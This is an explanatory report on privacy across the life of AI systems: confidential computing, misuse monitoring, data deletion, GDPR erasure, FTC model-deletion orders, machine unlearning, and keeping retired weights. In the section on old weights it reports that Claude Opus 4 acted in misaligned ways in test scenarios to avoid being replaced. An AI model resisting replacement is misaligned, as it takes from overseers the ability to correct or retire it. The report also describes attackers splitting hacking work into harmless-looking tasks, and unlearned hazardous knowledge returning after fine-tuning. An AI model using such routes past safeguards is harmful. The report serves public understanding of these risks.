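Encryption normally protects data while a company stores or sends it, but a computer has to decrypt the data to process it. Confidential computing protects data during processing too. Its central component is a "trusted execution environment", or enclave, a part of the hardware that processes data in isolation (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). According to Google's *Don't Trust, Verify*, the enclave shields data even from the cloud provider and the machine's operating system.

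The user also needs evidence that the right program is running inside the enclave. The hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the program. The user's device compares this fingerprint with a published one and sends the prompt only if the two match. The prompt is encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The model runs inside the enclave and returns an encrypted answer.

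Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* applies this method to AI features, and Meta promises that using them does not make messages available to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have studied the method for running language models in general, to protect both the model and the user's data. The same hardware could therefore help prevent theft of the model's weights.

An attestation proves which program an enclave ran, but that program could still copy every prompt to the police, so someone independent has to inspect the code. The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not a dishonest employee of the data centre. According to Meta's paper,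 the guarantees depend on which attackers a system is designed to resist.

A company could run a misuse classifier inside the enclave and release only its flags. In the earlier example, employees would then not read the conversations of the 100,000 innocent users. But the company would have 100,099 flags and no way to tell which 99 were right. It could act on all of them automatically, ask users to reveal their conversations, or unseal the flagged text, which would again let a person read it. The method works best when someone entitled to see the text can check the flags, as a bank's own security staff can, but a private individual has no one to do this.

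### Condition of release or surveillance

Anthropic presents monitoring as one reason a wide release is acceptable. Only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. If Anthropic could not look for people who get past those safeguards, it might have to offer Fable 5 to far fewer customers.

There is evidence that monitoring finds real attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic also used patterns across accounts to identify the distillation campaigns it alleges. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in justifying its retention policy.

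Monitoring is easier to justify for hacking than in the Tumbler Ridge case. When someone uses Claude to break into a company, the conversation records the attack itself. A reviewer who reads a user's messages about shooting people has to predict what that person will do elsewhere. The base-rate problem affects both, but a second review settles far more of the hacking cases. A company could reasonably keep logs to detect hacking and still be slow to report people for what they say.

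Critics argue that users cannot hold a company to limits on monitoring. The company can expand what it looks for, and a government with access to the logs could use them for mass surveillance. People may also stop asking for help if they know that staff may read their conversations. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might benefit from talking about them but stay silent for fear of a police visit, leaving him and others less safe.

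Stored conversations are also a target for theft. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet and held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Flagged conversations that a company has kept for two years are a smaller collection than a 30-day log of all conversations, but their theft would do more damage. If only one flag in a thousand is correct, nearly everyone in that collection is innocent.

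## Deleting data and retiring models

A thief cannot steal conversations that a company has already deleted. But deletion is hard because by the time a company wants to delete data, copies usually exist in several places, possibly including a trained model.

### What remains after a system is switched off

Suppose a hospital replaces its chatbot after four years. The software company that built it still has the training data and the weights. The hospital may have a fine-tuned copy of the model, and both organisations have logs and backups. The old chatbot still has an access key to the appointments diary, and the hospital's website continues to send patients to it.

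If nobody cancels the access key, an intruder who finds it can read or change appointments. Deleting the original weights does not delete the fine-tuned copy, which retains most of what the original learned. Restoring a backup can also undo deletions. If a hospital restores last year's backup after a server failure, it brings back every record in that backup that it has since deleted. The hospital still needs backups, and ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack. One solution is to encrypt each backup with a separate key and destroy that key when the backup expires.

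The thirteenth principle of ETSI's standard makes developers and system operators responsible for disposal and requires them to involve the data custodians. If they transfer or share ownership of training data or a model, they must securely dispose of it, which presumably means the copies they no longer need. If they decommission a system, they must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details".

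ETSI does not define "applicable data", set a deadline or require proof of deletion. The principle's title refers to models, but the rule on decommissioning does not mention model weights, so a company could argue that it may keep them. The standard also requires developers, operators and custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, which is more useful in practice because nobody would know what to delete without it.

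Products that depend on a model need time to adjust when it is changed or retired. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A hospital whose chatbot ran on that model would have two months to choose a replacement and test its medical advice. A rushed replacement could give patients worse advice, so retiring a model can threaten their physical safety even if the hospital deletes every file properly.

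### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have organisations delete their personal data, with exceptions for legal obligations and some research. The woman who asked about her antipsychotic drug could send a request to the forum, which could delete her post in seconds. She could also write to the AI developer, which could delete the post from its training set if it could find it.

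Neither deletion changes the model. The developer had already used her post to adjust the weights when she made her request, and the model does not consult the training set when it answers a question. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly find and erase one record in a model's weights, as they could delete a row from a database.

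Machine-learning researchers often assume that Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated. They think that requiring a developer to delete an entire model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law, because the developer also trained it on many other people's data. But the EDPB holds that the GDPR applies to the weights of a model that is not anonymous, so a developer cannot refuse a request just by saying that the right to erasure covers only the training data.

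A court might accept something less than deletion. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that when Google had to remove links from its search results, it was enough to hide them in the versions of its search engine for EU countries. Google did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. By analogy, a developer might satisfy a regulator by stopping its chatbot from revealing the woman's post. The analogy is imperfect, because a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while a developer whose model has memorised the post may hold the only remaining copy.

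### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also require a company to destroy a whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive and unfair business practices, has done this in several privacy cases. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

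In January 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, of misleading its users. According to the complaint, the company turned on face recognition by default for users outside three US states and the European Union and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete those photos. The final settlement, in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company had ninety days to destroy the models and told the FTC in January 2022 that it had done so.

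This remedy takes away what the company gained. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the face-recognition software it built with them. Mintz lists similar settlements with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms or products developed from them, and direct outside companies to do the same. Deleting the images alone would not have been enough, because the order addressed both a privacy failure and a system that made dangerous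 mistakes.

More recently, the FTC has settled privacy cases without ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data. The FTC said that OkCupid's founders had invested in that company and that OkCupid set no contractual limits on how it could use the data. The settlement prohibited OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that it required no payment or deletion. They quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view deletion orders as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

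The recipient, a face-recognition company called Clarifai, deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. It had held the photos since 2014, about twelve years. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, and that nobody had accused the company of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that some Democrats thought the settlement was too weak.

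Existing orders may also change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*).

Even a willing regulator would struggle to use this remedy against a large chatbot. Everalbum's users had supplied the photos for its models, so the data and the product were closely linked. A general-purpose model learns from a vast number of sources, and destroying it because one source was unlawful would also destroy what the developer had built lawfully. Developers and regulators therefore both have reason to want a way to remove part of what a model has learned.

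### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen data or knowledge. The most demanding version, exact unlearning, should produce the kind of model the developer would have had without ever using the data.

Exact unlearning cannot mean reproducing the same weights, because training involves chance. The software usually reads the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* the dataset, *x* the record to remove, and *U* the procedure for unlearning it. Unlearning is exact if, for any set *S* of possible models:

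P[U(M(D), D, x) ∈ S] = P[M(D without x) ∈ S]

In the differential privacy example, training without the woman's post would produce a model that can complete it once in 1,000 runs. Exact unlearning must produce such a model at the same rate, while differential privacy with ε = 2 would allow up to 7.4 in 1,000.

A developer can always meet this definition by deleting the record and training a new model from scratch, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive. Handling requests in batches would reduce the cost, but the developer would still have to keep retraining as new requests arrived.

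### SISA training

*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed a cheaper method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". Suppose a hospital wants a system that sorts doctors' referral letters by urgency, and has 100,000 old letters to train it on:

1. Sharding: the hospital divides the letters at random into 20 shards of 5,000, with each letter in only one shard.
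2. Isolation: it trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information during training. Each letter can therefore influence only one model.
3. Slicing: it divides each shard into ten slices of 500 letters. It trains the model on the first slice, saves a copy of the weights, adds the second slice, saves another copy, and so on.
4. Aggregation: when a new letter arrives, all 20 models rate its urgency, and the hospital uses the most common answer.

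If a patient asks the hospital to remove her letter, which is in the seventh slice of one shard, the hospital deletes the letter and every copy of the weights saved since it added that slice. It then restarts training from the copy saved after the sixth slice and repeats the remaining steps without the letter. The other 19 models were not trained on the letter, so they can stay as they are.

At most, the hospital has to retrain one model out of 20, or 5% of the ensemble (the whole group of models). Slicing reduces this further. If each step makes one pass through all the slices added so far, the seventh step covers seven slices, the eighth covers eight, and so on. The share of that model's training that the hospital must repeat is:

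(7 + 8 + 9 + 10) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 34 ÷ 55 ≈ 62%

That is about 3.1% of the training for the whole ensemble.

The saving shrinks if many people ask at once, a limitation that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. If 20 patients make requests and their letters are spread at random, each model has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of containing none of them. The expected number of models to retrain is therefore:

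20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

The hospital would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. If it knew in advance who was likely to ask for deletion, it could put those people's letters in the same shard and retrain fewer models. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that such knowledge can improve SISA.

SISA can also make a system less accurate, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), it works well for simple tasks but must be combined with other methods for complex ones. One such method is transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. The hospital could then remove a letter exactly from its own training, but it could not remove any personal data already in the starting model.

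*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's usual guarantee also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the models' outputs. But a patient may well ask for deletion because a system has revealed something about her. What a system reveals depends partly on how the hospital divided the data, so after such requests the division of the remaining letters may no longer resemble a fresh random one. The paper restores the guarantee by choosing each shard independently of the others and applying a further mathematical technique.

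SISA is much harder to use for chatbots. Developers have to plan for it before training, because, as Bogen and colleagues note, they cannot add it to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B. There is also no obvious way for twenty models to vote on a page of text, as they can on whether a letter is urgent. Even database queries required other ways of combining the models' results in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023). A chatbot developer using SISA would also have to run many language models to answer each question.

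Even exact unlearning removes only the records the developer finds. If other patients quoted the woman's post, copies may remain in several shards. Bogen and colleagues similarly ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should also cover family photos and pictures with that person in the background.

### Removal and suppression

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of retraining the model. For example, a developer can reverse the usual training adjustments for a chosen passage, so the model is less likely to produce it, while continuing to train on other text to limit the damage. Some methods come with a proof that the resulting model is similar to a retrained one. But Bogen and colleagues report that researchers developed nearly all of these for models with a limited range of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and that the methods do not readily transfer to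 models that generate text.

Most "unlearning" for chatbots aims at what Bogen and colleagues call output suppression. The developer trains the model to avoid certain answers, edits its weights, or adds a filter that blocks those answers before the user sees them. The model may still hold the information. Suppression would not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove the data itself.

A model may still produce information after the data containing it has been removed. The image generator CommonCanvas had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training set, but it could still draw a character very like him because the set included people's personal photographs of Mickey. Similarly, a chatbot retrained without any record of a woman's illness might infer it from records of similar people if a user supplied her age and address. Removal might satisfy her if she only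 objected to the developer using her post without permission, but if she feared exposure, the developer would also need to suppress the inference.

Suppression can also create a privacy problem, because a filter has to recognise what it should block. To stop a chatbot from paraphrasing the woman's post, the developer may have to keep a record of what she wrote. Bogen and colleagues compare this with a Facebook scheme that asked people to upload intimate images so that Facebook could recognise and remove them if they were shared without consent.

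The paper concludes that regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts to remove the information and how hard it is to extract afterwards, rather than expect perfect results. This standard would suit developers, and several of the paper's contributors work for Google and Microsoft, though others come from universities and civil society. It could still be demanding if, for example, a regulator asked a developer to test whether fine-tuning brings a patient's record back, and treated the effort as inadequate if it does.

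### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Developers have also tried to use unlearning to remove knowledge of weapons from models. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, said unlearning could help remove capabilities that might aid people in making explosives or biological or chemical weapons, or in carrying out cyberattacks.

Researchers often measured progress with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions, released in 2024, about biological, chemical and cyber risks. They tested a model before and after applying an unlearning method. If its score fell from 65% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, they took this as a sign that the model had lost the knowledge.

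A lower score can also mean that the model still holds the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer these questions. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model unlearned information about biological hazards, then regained its ability after further training on unrelated, harmless text. A developer that released such a model's weights could therefore not rely on the unlearning, since a customer might accidentally reverse it while adapting the model to another task.

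More recent experiments also suggest that, at least in small models, it is easier to keep dangerous knowledge out than to remove it later. In 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning brought back the text of hidden books, while the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data in 2025 were much harder to alter.

Users can give an unlearned model the missing information in the prompt, as they can with a filtered model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP do not usually check for it.

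It is also unclear how much to remove. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, but a model without any school chemistry would be useless to most students. With the woman's post, the developer at least knows which text she wants removed.

Suppression may still be worthwhile in a chatbot whose weights the company keeps secret, because an attacker also has to get past the company's other defences.

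### Whether to keep old weights

A retired model still contains any memorised personal data or dangerous knowledge it held while in use. A thief could run the old weights as easily as before, and fewer staff may be looking after them. These are good reasons to delete retired models, but some developers and researchers want to preserve them.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it used significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Researchers can learn from comparing old and new models, and some users value a particular model. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 behaved in misaligned ways to avoid replacement when it had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that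 making retirement less final will reduce such behaviour. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to store its models' weights as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The promise does not commit Anthropic to keeping the models available. Storage is cheap, but running each extra model for the public adds to the company's costs. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that it retired that model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users of its app, and to others on request. The company did not commit to doing the same for every model.

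Anthropic calls preservation a low-cost step, but its promise does not mention personal data or the cost of guarding a growing number of old models, each of which has to stay secure for as long as its contents could do harm. The phrase "the lifetime of Anthropic" also leaves open what happens if the company fails. Creditors might want to sell the weights, and a buyer could have very different plans for them.

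Investigators may also object to deletion. After an AI agent breaks into another organisation, they can see what it did from its logs, but they need the weights to rerun the model under different conditions and find out why. A patient who suspects that a model memorised her record also needs the model to prove it. If the company deletes the weights as soon as she complains, it may protect her privacy but destroy her evidence. A court may order a company to keep what it would otherwise delete, as with the ChatGPT logs in the copyright case.

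A company could keep one encrypted copy of a retired model on a computer with no network connection, require two people to authorise any access, and delete every other copy. This would preserve the model for research or an investigation, and in case its welfare matters, while making theft much harder. It would not satisfy someone with a valid claim to have their data erased, because the data would still be in the weights.

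Whether to delete a retired model depends on its historical value and how much private information it contains. A hospital's model fine-tuned on patients' records has little historical value and may contain a lot of private information, so the hospital should delete it once any investigation is over. There is a stronger case for storing a widely used general-purpose model offline, especially if tests find little personal data in it.

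Developers of open-weight models have fewer choices, because they cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. If such a developer learned that its model could reproduce the woman's post, it could publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. An order like the one against Everalbum would make the developer delete its own copy, but nobody would have a complete list of who held the others.
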